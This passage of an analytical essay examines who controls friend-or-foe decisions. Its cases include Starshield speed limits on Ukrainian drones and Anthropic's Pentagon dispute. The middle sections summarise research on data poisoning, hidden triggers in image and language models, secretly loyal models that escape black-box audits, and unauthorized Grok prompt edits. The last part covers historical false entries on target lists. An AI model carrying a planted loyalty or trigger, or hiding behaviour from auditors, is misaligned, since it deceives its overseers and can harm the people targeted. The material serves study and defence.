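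On 14 October 2026, Ukrainian drones using Starshield began losing their connections at speeds above 160 kilometers per hour. The next day the threshold fell to between 60 and 80, then rose again. The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions* describes drones that lost contact for 10 to 20 seconds at 110 to 120 kilometers per hour. At 115 kilometers per hour, a drone travels 320 to 640 meters in that time without contact with its operator. Some units canceled missions, and others flew their drones more slowly, which made them easier for Russian gunners to hit.

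Kuragina cites Oko Gora, a project that tracks strikes from public evidence. Oko Gora recorded 71% fewer hits on Russian equipment that day than the average for the previous month. Counts for a single day can vary for other reasons, such as bad weather, but a fall this large fits what the drone operators described.

Someone changed one number in a rule without warning the Ukrainian units, and the change affected them even though their terminals were still on the allowlist.

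It is still unclear who ordered the restrictions on Ukraine's use of Starshield. Musk wrote that the US government owns and controls Starshield, and that the military and ultimately the president decide on any speed limits. Trump administration officials told the news site Axios that the government did not control SpaceX and had not ordered the restrictions. But two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). At the time, Washington was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. A senior US official replied that the president had never made such a request, which leaves open whether somebody else in the White House did.

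These accounts can't all be right. A decision in Washington seems the most likely explanation, since Musk and the three officials both suggest it and the limits began during a political dispute. But the government whose drones were failing had to call the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon to ask what had happened.

The limits ended on 24 October, but on 12 November President Volodymyr Zelensky reported new "systematic speed restrictions" along the front and over Russian-occupied areas (Cook, 2026, *Ukraine hit by new "systematic" Starshield restrictions, says Zelensky*). By 27 November the restrictions applied only over occupied territory (Myronyshena, 2026, *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*). Zelensky said that SpaceX was responsible for the technical side but that he didn't know who had made the political decision (h.ua, 2026, *Зеленський*).

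A speed limit that depends on location works much like a rule about targets. Ukraine can use fast drones on its own side of the front, but it has more trouble hitting Russian vehicles behind Russian lines or intercepting jet-powered attack drones before they cross the front. Whoever set the limit did not change a Ukrainian target list but still influenced what Ukraine could attack.

Ukraine has no quick replacement for SpaceX's satellite network. Kuragina writes that an independent network would take years to build, and that the most realistic alternative is to combine other communication channels with drones that can operate more autonomously. Such drones would depend more on whoever writes their software, although they would rely less on SpaceX.

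### Limits on an AI model after delivery

Companies that supply AI models to armed forces can also limit how the models are used. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had a contract that barred the Pentagon from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 26 February, Anthropic refused to accept such a term. The next week Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a later court opinion.

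A ban in a contract doesn't by itself stop a model from doing anything. If the supplier finds out that a customer has broken the ban, it can complain, sue or end the service. Claude was reportedly still suggesting targets inside the Maven system two days after Anthropic's refusal, when the war with Iran began.

A company can also train a model to refuse certain requests, and that limit stays in place wherever the model runs. If the company runs the model on its own servers, it can later add or lift such a limit overnight by replacing the model, much as someone changed Starshield's speed limit. A customer with a fixed copy on its own computers decides whether to install any new version the company offers.

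Two courts have ruled differently on the Pentagon's response. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California permanently blocked the supply chain label and related measures as unlawful retaliation. Under her decision, the Pentagon may stop buying Claude but may not punish Anthropic for its refusal (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel exclusion under a different law (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Two of the three judges found "ample support" for the department's view that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk.

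On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

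Neither ruling, as reported, lets the Pentagon lift Anthropic's limits and keep using Claude. The company can set its terms, and the department can reject them and buy a different model. It is still disputed how far the government may go in excluding a company that refuses to lift its limits, and this affects how freely the next supplier can insist on its own.

If the next supplier accepts "any lawful use", the department will set the limits on how the model is used, through its own directives and commanders. But the supplier could still have trained something into the model without the department knowing, such as a secret loyalty.

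## Friend-or-foe judgments inside trained models

The criteria a trained model uses to tell friend from foe are spread across its weights, which often number in the millions or billions. A buyer who suspects a secret loyalty therefore can't find it by reading through a list, as a clerk can with a gate's allowlist.

Suppose the depot's gun now relies on a camera to recognize drones. Its designers collected photographs of drones, and annotators labeled each one "ours" or "intruder". A training program then repeatedly adjusted a model's weights until the model's answers mostly matched the labels. When a new drone appears, the model scores its picture from 0 to 100 for how hostile the drone looks, and the gun fires if the score reaches a threshold.

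This model sorts every possible drone into friend or foe, including types that nobody photographed. The staff have to show it a picture of a particular drone to find out how it sorts that drone. The same is true of models that recognize vehicles, uniforms or faces. If most of the training photographs of enemy soldiers showed snow, a model may treat snow as a sign of an enemy, and the staff won't find that rule written in any file.

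*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) points out that a model learns its behavior from data, whereas developers write the rules of ordinary software explicitly. Altered training examples can therefore change how a model behaves without leaving an obvious trace in the finished model.

### Who can change what a model recognizes

| What changes | Who can usually change it | What a reviewer can inspect |
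|---|---|---|
| Training images | The developer's data staff, and anyone who publishes images that the developer downloads | The image collection, if the developer kept it |
| Labels | Annotators, often at an outside contractor | Every label, though there may be millions |
| Weights | Engineers who train the model or install its file | Whether the file changed, but not what the change means |
| Firing threshold | Engineers who connect the model to the weapon, or officers with access to its settings | The number |
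| Instructions | Staff who run a model that accepts written instructions | The text |

Armed forces rarely publish who may set a particular weapon's firing threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether the manufacturer or an officer at the base has that power.

The people in the first two rows may never have heard of the depot. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers often get data for later training from outside contractors, which an adversary could infiltrate. An annotator who labels a few hundred pictures of one drone "ours" could cause every weapon that later uses the model to treat that drone as friendly.

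### Moving the firing threshold

In an invented example, 1,000 friendly drones and 50 hostile ones fly past the depot's camera in a year. Tests have shown how often the model's score reaches each of three thresholds.

| Threshold | Friends engaged | Foes engaged | Friends as a share of all drones engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 (1%) | 40 (80%) | 20% |
| 70 | 40 (4%) | 46 (92%) | 47% |
| 50 | 100 (10%) | 49 (98%) | 67% |

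An officer who lowers the threshold from 90 to 70 stops six more hostile drones and shoots down 30 more friendly ones. The list entries and the weights are still the ones the testers approved. The officer can truthfully defend the change by saying that the gun now catches 92% of intruders instead of 80%. That figure leaves out the friendly drones. They outnumber the hostile ones by twenty to one, so even a small error rate among them causes many losses.

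If the software allows a separate threshold for each type of drone, raising the threshold for one type to 100 comes close to deleting that type from the foe list.

The threshold is easy to read, but the effect of setting it to 90 depends on the model's weights. If a retrained model gives friendly drones slightly higher scores, the gun will shoot down more of them at the same threshold, and a reviewer who checks only the settings file will still see 90. Testers have to measure the error rates again whenever the weights or the threshold change.

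### Altered training data and hidden triggers

Data poisoning means tampering with a model's training examples to change how it behaves. An attacker can use it to make the model worse overall, which testers are likely to notice. An attacker can also use it to plant a hidden trigger, or backdoor, which is harder to find because the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular word, pattern or marking.

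Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trying to make them produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. This took about the same number of altered training documents at every model size; 250 were enough, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the trigger's effect.

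Large training sets therefore don't protect a model by diluting the bad examples, at least for models of up to 13 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Gibberish is also very simple to teach. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) needed fewer than 900 examples to teach a 7-billion-parameter model a fixed response to a fixed phrase, but about 60,000 to teach it a loyalty to one politician that it had to express in varied conversations.

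Hidden triggers also work well in simple image models. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), the trigger worked 97% to 100% of the time on small classifiers of handwritten digits and clothing. Their accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by at most 3.3 percentage points, so a routine accuracy test might not have revealed the trigger.

A targeting camera has a harder task than these classifiers because it must find the objects in a scene before naming them. Studies conflict on how easily altered training data can compromise such object detectors. *CIS-BA* (2025) reports that a trigger became reliable once altered pictures exceeded about 0.9% of the training data. *BadDet+* (2026) found that with existing methods, altered data alone could not make detectors reliably overlook an object. It could make some types of detector misname an object, but only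 when more than half of the data was altered. Stronger effects required control over the training process. If that holds generally, an engineer who runs the training is a greater threat than a stranger who posts altered pictures online.

Little of this research concerns military targets. One exception is *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), from the Dutch research organization TNO. The team collected 1,456 pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks, and altered part of the training set so that a detector would label other vehicles as military trucks when they carried a visible pattern. With 20% of the pictures altered, the pattern worked at most 10% of the time. With 40% altered, it worked up to 52% of the time, but the detector's score on normal pictures fell from 94 to about 72 out of 100, which its owner would probably notice. Even the 52% may overstate the pattern's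 effect, because the damaged detectors often mislabeled vehicles that didn't carry it.

Liezenga and colleagues also built a tool that looks for such patterns in training pictures. Given one altered and one clean picture of military vehicles, it would rate the altered one as more suspicious about 94% of the time. It would not detect an attack that changed only the labels, because that would leave no pattern in the pictures.

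The basic risk probably transfers to weapons, because military developers increasingly use the same public datasets and ready-made models as everybody else. The quantities don't transfer, because the figure of 250 documents can't be used to estimate how many tank photographs an attacker would need, and TNO's collection was small, with the vehicles unusually large in the frame. None of these experiments tested the recognition software of a weapon in service.

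Banerjee and Aarne warn that someone could train autonomous military systems to avoid engaging targets that display a certain visual marker. The marker would work much like an IFF key that the controlling authority had not issued. The system would treat any vehicle painted with it as a friend, and the authority could not cancel the marker because it wouldn't know about it. Ordinary testing would be little help. If the marker appears in none of 10,000 test photographs, the model will get the same result whether or not it has been trained to respond to the marker.

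### Unauthorized changes to Grok's instructions

Some models also accept written instructions, which can be changed without any training. A chatbot's system prompt is text the model receives before each conversation, and an edit to it can affect every user at once. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has acknowledged two unauthorized changes to the prompts of its chatbot, Grok.

In February 2025, an xAI employee added an instruction to Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said the employee thought the change would help and made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Users spotted the instruction because xAI let them read the prompt, and the company then removed the instruction.

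The second change took effect at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies on the social network X, according to Arab News (2025). xAI blamed an employee's change that instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. This time the company had a review process for prompt changes, but it said in a statement reproduced by VentureBeat that the change had "circumvented" the process.

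xAI promised additional checks on employees who change prompts. It also promised to publish the prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that November that the company was regularly publishing them. But in July, after Grok had posted antisemitic remarks, xAI blamed a prompt containing a sentence that did not appear in the published history. The software developer Simon Willison noticed the gap and pointed out that xAI's staff were updating the public copy by hand. A published prompt is useful as a check only if it matches the one that the model receives.

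Both edits were clumsy, and the product had a very large audience. Users could read the first edit, and the second produced answers so strange that people asked what was wrong. A model on a classified military network has far fewer users, and they may not be allowed to see its prompt. If someone told it to rate reports about one militia as slightly less urgent, its answers would still look normal.

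### What makes a loyalty secret

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of a 2026 paper, defines a model as having a secret loyalty if someone has intentionally caused it to advance the interests of a specific actor, called the principal, and nobody discloses this in regular operation to the model's operators, auditors, users or other affected people. The definition excludes a model that openly favors its owner's products, because that loyalty is not secret, and a model secretly sabotaged to work badly for everyone, because it has no principal.

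The abstract of *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* gives a similar definition that doesn't mention intention. That difference affects how to classify a third Grok episode. In July 2025, users found that a new version, Grok 4, looked up Musk's opinions before it answered some political questions. In a statement that Willison quotes, xAI explained that when people asked Grok what it thought, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, and searched for what Musk or the company had said. xAI then added an instruction to rely on independent analysis. If the explanation is right, Grok 4 fits only the looser definition. Even with no culprit, a targeting model that spared one faction's trucks by accident would be just as dangerous as one designed to do so.

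Secret loyalties also differ in how many situations activate them and how freely the model chooses what to do. A drone classifier that treats one marking as friendly is narrow in both respects, while a planning assistant that looks for any opportunity to help a certain general is broad in both. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* considers the broader kinds more worrying, and Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that they could help a small group seize power. Researchers have so far built narrow loyalties. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, whether current methods can produce broad ones is still an open question.

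### What auditors can and cannot find

Lamerton and Roger gave language models of three sizes, the largest with 32 billion parameters, a narrow loyalty to one politician. When a user with extreme views proposed something harmful that would benefit this politician, the models encouraged it about 70% of the time. They encouraged harmful proposals that would benefit other politicians at most 1% of the time, and otherwise behaved like normal assistants.

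The researchers then tested the models with black-box audits, in which the auditor can send messages and read the replies but can't look inside the model. Auditors found nothing when they knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty, and still found nothing when they knew what kind of conversation activated it. They did better when they knew the politician's name, but no technique succeeded in more than 17% of attempts on the three main models.

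An auditor could test each suspected principal in turn and compare the results, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With 50 possible principals, 200 possible activating situations and 20 conversations for each pair, the audit would need 200,000 conversations. Someone would also have to think of the right principal in advance.

Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger asked another AI model to rate random samples for how concerning they were. When one-eighth of the data was altered, five of the seven samples with the highest rating were altered. When about 3% was altered, one of the three samples with the highest rating was altered, which would still be enough to start an investigation. A customer who receives only the finished model can't run this check. The check also isn't conclusive. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites experiments in which innocent-looking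 data passed on hidden traits.

The results for hidden behaviors in general are less bleak. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, including a secret loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat, and in 58% with the best tool, which uses a second AI model to write many varied prompts. Tools that examine a model's internal activity did worse than the best prompting tools. These averages include easy cases such as flattery, which shows up in everyday answers, so they probably overstate an auditor's chances of finding a loyalty that rarely activates.

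*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that doesn't require auditors to guess what activates the behavior. They briefly train a model on examples that openly show the behavior they suspect, changing only a small part of the model. A model that already has the behavior picks it up more readily than one that doesn't. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the unaltered original, but the model with a secret loyalty was not among the seven. Auditors must still suspect the right kind of behavior, and the paper does not compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

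Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* says that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty today. That is hard to reconcile with Lamerton and Roger's result unless Forethought has broader loyalties in mind. A model that looks for ways to help its principal in every conversation gives auditors much more to notice. A targeting model that reacts to one marking would give them very little, and they couldn't interview it, because an image classifier only returns labels and scores.

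### Would a readable list solve the problem?

One solution is to keep the friend-or-foe list outside the model. The depot could store a short text file with the rule "engage military trucks, never engage civilian cars", and use the model only to identify objects in the camera images. Officers could read the file, compare it with last month's copy and approve each change.

This would help by separating the decision about whom to attack from the recognition of objects, and by preventing a retrained model from adding a new category of target by itself. For some entries it works almost completely. If the file forbids fire toward the clinic's coordinates, enforcing the rule requires only knowing where the gun is pointing, so a corrupted image model can't override it.

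But most entries describe a kind of thing, and the model still determines what matches the description. In TNO's experiment, the list of categories was always "civilian car, military truck, military tank", but the altered training data changed which vehicles the detector classified as "military truck". With such a detector, the depot's gun could fire on a civilian car even though the file protects civilian cars, because the model would have labeled the car a military truck before the software checked the file. An auditor who compared the file with its approved version would find them identical.

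The Pentagon's rule that substantially different algorithms need a new review has a similar weakness. If a weapon is approved for "military trucks", retraining its detector can change which vehicles it identifies as targets without changing the written target set. Someone has to decide whether the new weights count as a substantial difference.

A second model could check the first, and the gun could hold fire when they disagree, but the second model needs protection too. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites a 2026 experiment in which 32 altered examples were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a classifier that serves as a safety filter. Forethought's 2025 report recommends that armed forces buy AI systems from several independent providers, which would force an insider at one company to find an accomplice at another. But if both companies trained their models on the same public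 photographs, one set of altered pictures could have reached both models.

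## Insiders who put false entries on lists

A false accusation or a few keystrokes may be enough to put a person on a list of enemies, and people were using both methods long before armed forces used AI. Tampering with a trained model, by contrast, takes technical skill.

### False reports and false entries

Suppose a jealous colleague wants to keep Maria out of the depot and falsely tells the security officer that she passes ammunition to smugglers. If the officer believes this, a clerk deletes her from the gate's allowlist. An inspector who later checks the deletion will find a genuine report, decision and signature, because the colleague corrupted the information used to update the list.

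If a dishonest clerk deletes Maria's entry directly from the list without any report, the inspector will find no paperwork for the deletion unless the clerk has forged it.

Comparing the list with its paperwork can therefore expose the clerk, but to expose the colleague, someone would have to investigate Maria again without relying on the original report. Armed forces at war rarely have time for that, and by then they may have killed the listed person.

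### The Phoenix program's blacklists

The Phoenix program, or Phung Hoang in Vietnamese, began in South Vietnam in the late 1960s. It aimed to identify members of the Viet Cong's secret political organization, such as tax collectors and recruiters, and to capture them, kill them or persuade them to change sides. Americans funded and advised district and provincial intelligence centers, where Vietnamese police, soldiers and other officials pooled their agents' reports. In *Interview with William Egan Colby* (Vietnam: Television History, 1981), Colby, the American official who had overseen the program, described the war as mainly a struggle in the villages between the communists' secret organization and the government's.

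Many people could supply names. Readex, a publisher of newspaper archives, lists Vietnamese police, rural development teams, paid informants, defectors and people detained during operations. Any of them might have had a rival or creditor to name, and detainees could also hope that naming someone would end their interrogation. Critics accused officials and informants of denouncing personal enemies and of extorting money from villagers by threatening to report them.

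If an official extorts money from people to keep them off a list, a real Viet Cong tax collector with plenty of cash can stay off it, while an innocent farmer who can't pay goes on it.

Readex also mentions procedural safeguards that were supposed to guarantee due process. Requiring several reports before an arrest is a good safeguard only if the reports are independent. A landlord who wants to get rid of a tenant can make a false report to the police, then have a cousin repeat it to the army and a debtor repeat it to the rural development team. The district center then has matching reports from three agencies, all of which originated with the landlord.

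On 19 July 1971, Colby told a House subcommittee that the program had led to "occasional" political assassinations and killings of civilians suspected of working for the Viet Cong. *U.S. Aide Defends Pacification Program in Vietnam Despite Killings of Civilians* reported that Colby thought the benefits outweighed these abuses. He said 20,587 people had been killed since 1968, including 3,560 in the first five months of 1971, or about 700 a month.

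Colby had strong reasons to play down the abuses, so this admission is good evidence that they happened but much weaker evidence that they were rare. If even 2% of the deaths resulted from false denunciations, that would be about 400 people.

Later official statements don't settle the matter. For Colby's confirmation hearings in 1973, the CIA's staff prepared a briefing titled *Everything Senators Might Want to Know About Phoenix*. They double-checked the figures but took much of the text from Colby's own earlier statements, partly "to ensure consistency", so the briefing's agreement with the 1971 testimony confirmed very little.

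Scholars who defend the program argue that it had badly damaged the communist organization by 1971 and failed only after the Americans stopped taking part in 1972 and 1973. They also point out that most of the dead were killed by soldiers in ordinary fighting, not in raids on a named person. In such cases a false label did not cause the death, but it could conceal that the person killed was a civilian, much as falsified strike records in the same war concealed where bombs had fallen.

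Phoenix's defenders may be right about the damage it did to the Viet Cong, but a program can catch thousands of real members and still kill people whose neighbors lied about them. Even an accurate name could lead to the wrong person. In Warrior Maven's *The CIA's Counterinsurgency in Vietnam Was Brutal and Effective*, Vincent Okamoto, a former intelligence liaison officer for the program, recalls how hard it was to find the people on the blacklist.

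### Local rivals and American raids in Afghanistan

After the United States invaded Afghanistan in late 2001, an anti-Taliban warlord named Gul Agha Sherzai became governor of Kandahar with American backing. His network supplied the American base there with fuel, workers, gunmen and intelligence. Gopal reports in *How to Create an Afghan Blackwater* that special forces and CIA officers spent several hours a day reading intelligence reports, almost all of them from Sherzai's network. They worked closely with Sherzai's ally Hajji Gulalai, who ran the local spy agency. A former special forces soldier told Gopal that Gulalai gave them intelligence and they let him do whatever he wanted.

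This network accused Hajji Burget Khan, among others. He was an elderly tribal leader who had persuaded hundreds of former Taliban fighters to support the new government. In May 2002, American and allied soldiers raided his home before dawn, shot him, and took him and 54 other men away. Accounts differ on whether he died of his wounds on the way to the base or from a blow to the head in custody. American officials called the raid "definitely a success", but the other captives turned out to support the new government too, and the Americans released them after five days.

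According to the intelligence, Burget Khan had been meeting senior Taliban leaders. He had met them, but he was trying to win them over to the government. An analyst who checked whether the meetings took place would have confirmed the accusation. Gopal writes that the case against Khan came almost entirely from Sherzai and his allies, and quotes a member of the Kandahar government who said Sherzai saw Khan, a popular leader, as a threat.

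That August, American forces arrested all 95 officers of a police precinct in the same district. The government called them "al Qaeda-Taliban". Within days, Sherzai's men had taken over the precinct. The Americans eventually released the officers, and a government spokesman admitted that they were loyal to another tribal leader and that officials "never had hard evidence" against them. This case is in some ways more convincing than the raid on Burget Khan because the government withdrew its own accusation after its allies had taken the officers' jobs.

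Gopal's account is a journalist's reconstruction from interviews with villagers, officials and soldiers, not a court finding, and it doesn't prove that Sherzai personally invented a particular report. But it does explain why false reports could become so common. Gopal argues that by spring 2002, al-Qaeda had fled the country and the Taliban had largely surrendered, but the Americans still had orders to find terrorists.

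In one year, informants in a hypothetical district file 100 accurate reports about insurgents and 20 false ones about personal enemies, so one report in six is false. Then most of the insurgents leave. The next year, the informants file only five accurate reports but another 20 false ones, because they have as many personal enemies as before. Now 80% of the reports are false, even though the informants are no more dishonest. Analysts who learned to trust them in the first year would be badly misled in the second.

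A false entry can also become true if it drives the person listed to join the enemy. Akhtar Muhammad Mansur, the former head of the Taliban's air force, had retired and offered to support the new government. When he learned that he was on the American target list, he fled to Pakistan, and years later he became one of the insurgency's leaders. Anyone who reviewed the old list then would have concluded that his entry had been correct from the start.

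### When a rival benefits from a mistake

Some raids helped a local rival who may have had nothing to do with them. In January 2002, American soldiers attacked two compounds at Hazar Qadam, in Uruzgan province, killing 16 people and capturing 27. The Afghan fighters there had joined the new government's side two weeks earlier. *The Raid at Hazar Qadam* (Krivdo, 2017), an article in a US Army history journal, blames out-of-date intelligence and says Afghan officials had not reported that the fighters had switched sides.

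According to TIME's *How the U.S. Killed the Wrong Afghans*, the raid wiped out the local opposition to Younis, a warlord with strong Taliban links who seems to have inherited the district's largest stock of weapons. This gives him a possible motive for misleading the Americans, but it isn't evidence that he did. Krivdo's explanation requires only that an official failed to send a message.

The soldiers nearly discovered the mistake. After they found a flag of the new government at one compound and an Afghan national flag at the other, their commander asked headquarters to check again for friendly forces at the site, and headquarters said there were none. It had probably consulted the same information that had led to the raid, so a second check could not reveal the mistake.

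The 2008 raid on Azizabad, in western Afghanistan, at first seems a much clearer case of deliberate deception. According to a US congressional inquiry, the security company ArmorGroup hired guards for a nearby air base through two feuding warlords, whom its staff called Mr. White and Mr. Pink. Mr. Pink killed Mr. White in December 2007, and the company kept working with his successor, whom it called Mr. White II.

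On 21 August 2008, two Afghan informants told an American sergeant that Mullah Sadeq, a Taliban commander, would be at Mr. White II's house in Azizabad that night. Sadeq was on the military's target list. American and Afghan troops came under fire as they approached the village, and aircraft then bombed it. The American investigation counted about 55 dead, including 22 militants, whereas Afghan and UN investigations found that around 90 civilians had been killed. An Afghan court sentenced Mohammad Nader to death for giving the Americans "wrong information", according to *Afghan sentenced to death over killer US air strikes*.

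But the tip may have been at least partly true. An American officer separately told the Marines that Mr. White II was Sadeq's uncle and that Sadeq was seeking a deal through him, possibly to reconcile with the government. After the battle, soldiers found anti-tank mines, machine guns and thousands of rounds of ammunition. A lower Afghan court blamed an informant, but its verdict doesn't establish why the informant lied or whether every part of the tip was false.

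Mr. White II died in the raid, along with seven of his men who worked as guards for ArmorGroup or its sister company. American investigators accepted that some of the militants they had counted may have been these guards. The guards were on the air base's payroll, but the raiding force treated them as foes. Other American officers knew that Mr. White II supplied guards to the airfield, but the senior Army intelligence officer at a nearby base did not. Nobody had to make a false entry for the two lists to conflict, and an informant who knew about the conflict could have exploited it.

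Families usually can't find out who accused their dead relatives. After American soldiers killed five members of a family in Paktia province, the family demanded to know who had supplied the false intelligence. KabulNow's *How US soldiers killed five members of a family in Paktia* (2021) reports that the family suspected a Taliban member or a local rival. American officers came to their house to apologize, bringing sheep, rice and cash. Armies have good reason to keep informants' names secret, since the Taliban would have killed many of them, but the secrecy also protects informants who lied.

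### Two men and one telephone in Takhar

On 2 September 2010, an American air strike in Takhar province in northern Afghanistan killed Zabet Amanullah and nine other men traveling in an election campaign convoy. The US-led coalition announced that it had killed Muhammad Amin, the Taliban's shadow deputy governor of the province. *The Takhar attack* (Clark, 2011), an inquiry for the Kabul research organization Afghanistan Analysts Network, found that Amanullah and Amin were different men. Amanullah was a former Taliban commander who had laid down his arms in 2001. Amin was alive, and a researcher interviewed him in Pakistan.

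Analysts started with information from a detainee in American custody, which helped them identify Amin and map the phones of people around him. One of those phones was in Kabul. The analysts came to believe that Amin had taken over its SIM card and started calling himself Zabet Amanullah, but the man using that name was the real Amanullah. emptywheel's *Killing Democracy with Bad Intelligence*, a blog post that quotes Clark's report at length, includes Amin's statement that he and Amanullah had spoken by phone about two days before the attack.

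Amanullah was well known in the province, and a phone call to almost any local official could have established who he was. But the analysts never looked into his background. When Clark asked about the real Amanullah, officers said they had been targeting the telephones, not tracking a name. By that reasoning, no fact about Amanullah could have shown that they had the wrong man.

Many Afghans suspected a malicious tip from Qazi Kabir, a powerful local politician and old rival of Amanullah who won a seat in parliament about two weeks after the strike. The officers told Clark that they had received no such tip, had learned to be wary of false allegations, and had never heard of Kabir. Kabir also denied it. They would probably have denied a tip even if there had been one, but the confusion over the phones explains the strike without one. The Takhar case is therefore good evidence that false information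 reached a target list, but weak evidence that someone deliberately denounced Amanullah.

The coalition stood by its account, and its assessment team called the intelligence "extremely accurate" in a statement distributed by DVIDS, the US military's media service. In May 2011, a spokesman insisted that intelligence received after the strike had confirmed Amin's death, the American public radio station WEKU (2011) reported. By then the researcher Michael Semple had found a man who carried identity papers in Amin's name and matched nearly all the personal details the Americans had recorded. Clark's account is far more convincing, since the coalition's confirmation presumably came from the same kind of intelligence that had led it to confuse the two men.

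### The immigration officer's wife

In Britain, an immigration officer who wanted to get rid of his wife waited until she was visiting family in Pakistan and added her to a watchlist, according to press reports from early 2011. *Husband puts his wife on terrorist watch list* (Langton) says the officer illegally accessed government databases and recorded her as someone whose presence in the country was "not conducive to the public good". She could not return to Britain for three years.

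Unlike the Afghan informants, the officer did not have to persuade anyone. The airport staff could see that his wife was on the list and had no reason to ask why. They also refused to tell her. In Raw Story's *Woman stuck for three years in Pakistan* (2011), an anonymous source in the immigration service says the wife had expected her husband to find out what had gone wrong. A victim's complaint is usually one of the better ways to discover a false entry, but she complained to the person who had made the entry.

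The deception ended when the officer applied for a promotion and a routine security check on his family turned up his wife's name on the list. If he had not applied, the entry might have stayed in place much longer. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, dismissed him for gross misconduct.

The ministry confirmed the dismissal, which makes this the best-supported case of an insider deliberately changing a list for a personal motive. Other details are less certain. Some reports call the list a "no-fly list" and others a "terrorist watch list", and the account of the marriage comes mainly from an anonymous colleague. *UK Immigration Officer Puts Wife on the No-Fly List* (Schneier, 2011), a security expert's blog post, focuses more on how easily an officer could add someone without evidence and how little anyone audited the list afterward.

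Random spot checks would probably have missed her entry, just as they could easily miss Russia's false Starlink registrations. A search for entries that match relatives of the staff who made them would have found it at once. This search detects conflicts of interest, so it works even when auditors know nothing about the person listed.

### Extra phones in Athens

Telephone exchanges contain a lawful interception function, which copies calls on phones the authorities have permission to tap. In 2004 and 2005, unauthorized software in Vodafone Greece's exchanges used this function to tap about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. The software also hid the taps from the company's operators.

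In Athens, the software that controlled the list of tapped phones also controlled what the operators could see of it, and it hid the extra phones. An honest employee could have compared the displayed list with the court orders every morning without finding the taps. The immigration officer's false entry, by contrast, was in plain view, and anyone who asked about it could have found it.

The intruders' software had about 6,500 lines of code, according to The Register (2007). Vodafone was not looking for the software when it asked Ericsson, the Swedish manufacturer of the exchanges, to find out why text messages were going undelivered. Ericsson's engineers traced the fault and discovered the hidden code after the tapping had gone on for about seven months.

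Vodafone then damaged the evidence. It removed the software instead of monitoring it to find out who was using it. It also erased important logs and, in July 2005, destroyed the visitor books at one exchange. Greek regulators fined the company €76 million. Diomidis Spinellis, a computer scientist who studied the case, wrote in *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* that logging and proper procedure had both been badly lacking.

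No one has yet proved that an insider was involved. Prevelakis and Spinellis, in the main published study of the affair, concluded that highly skilled people had either broken in from outside or had help from an agent within the company. The Register notes that a Greek firm, Intracom Telecom, had written much of Ericsson's software for these exchanges, so people in Athens had the necessary skills. This increases the number of possible suspects without identifying the culprit. The visitor books might have shown who had been inside the building.

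Kostas Tsalikidis, Vodafone Greece's head of network design, died on 9 March 2005, a few days after the company confirmed the tapping. Investigators later reexamined whether his death was suicide. His death raised much suspicion about the affair, but it does not prove that he helped the intruders or knew who they were.

Speculation about the motive has centered on foreign intelligence agencies, especially the American NSA, which also generates IFF keys, as The Register reported. In 2015 Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for a former US embassy official. The warrant is an accusation, and even if proven, it would not show whether someone at Vodafone had let the intruders in.

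### An honest mistake with the same effect

In 2004, an FBI agent mistakenly nominated Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, for the no-fly list, the American government's list of people who may not board airliners. The form asked agents to tick the lists on which a person should not appear, but the agent misread it and ticked the boxes the opposite way.

The agent learned of the mistake eight years later, while giving evidence in Ibrahim's lawsuit, according to the court order quoted by the civil liberties site Papers, Please! (2014). By then the government had barred Ibrahim from boarding a plane and denied her a visa to return to the United States. The case went to trial in December 2013, and the judge ruled the next month (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order for Relief*).

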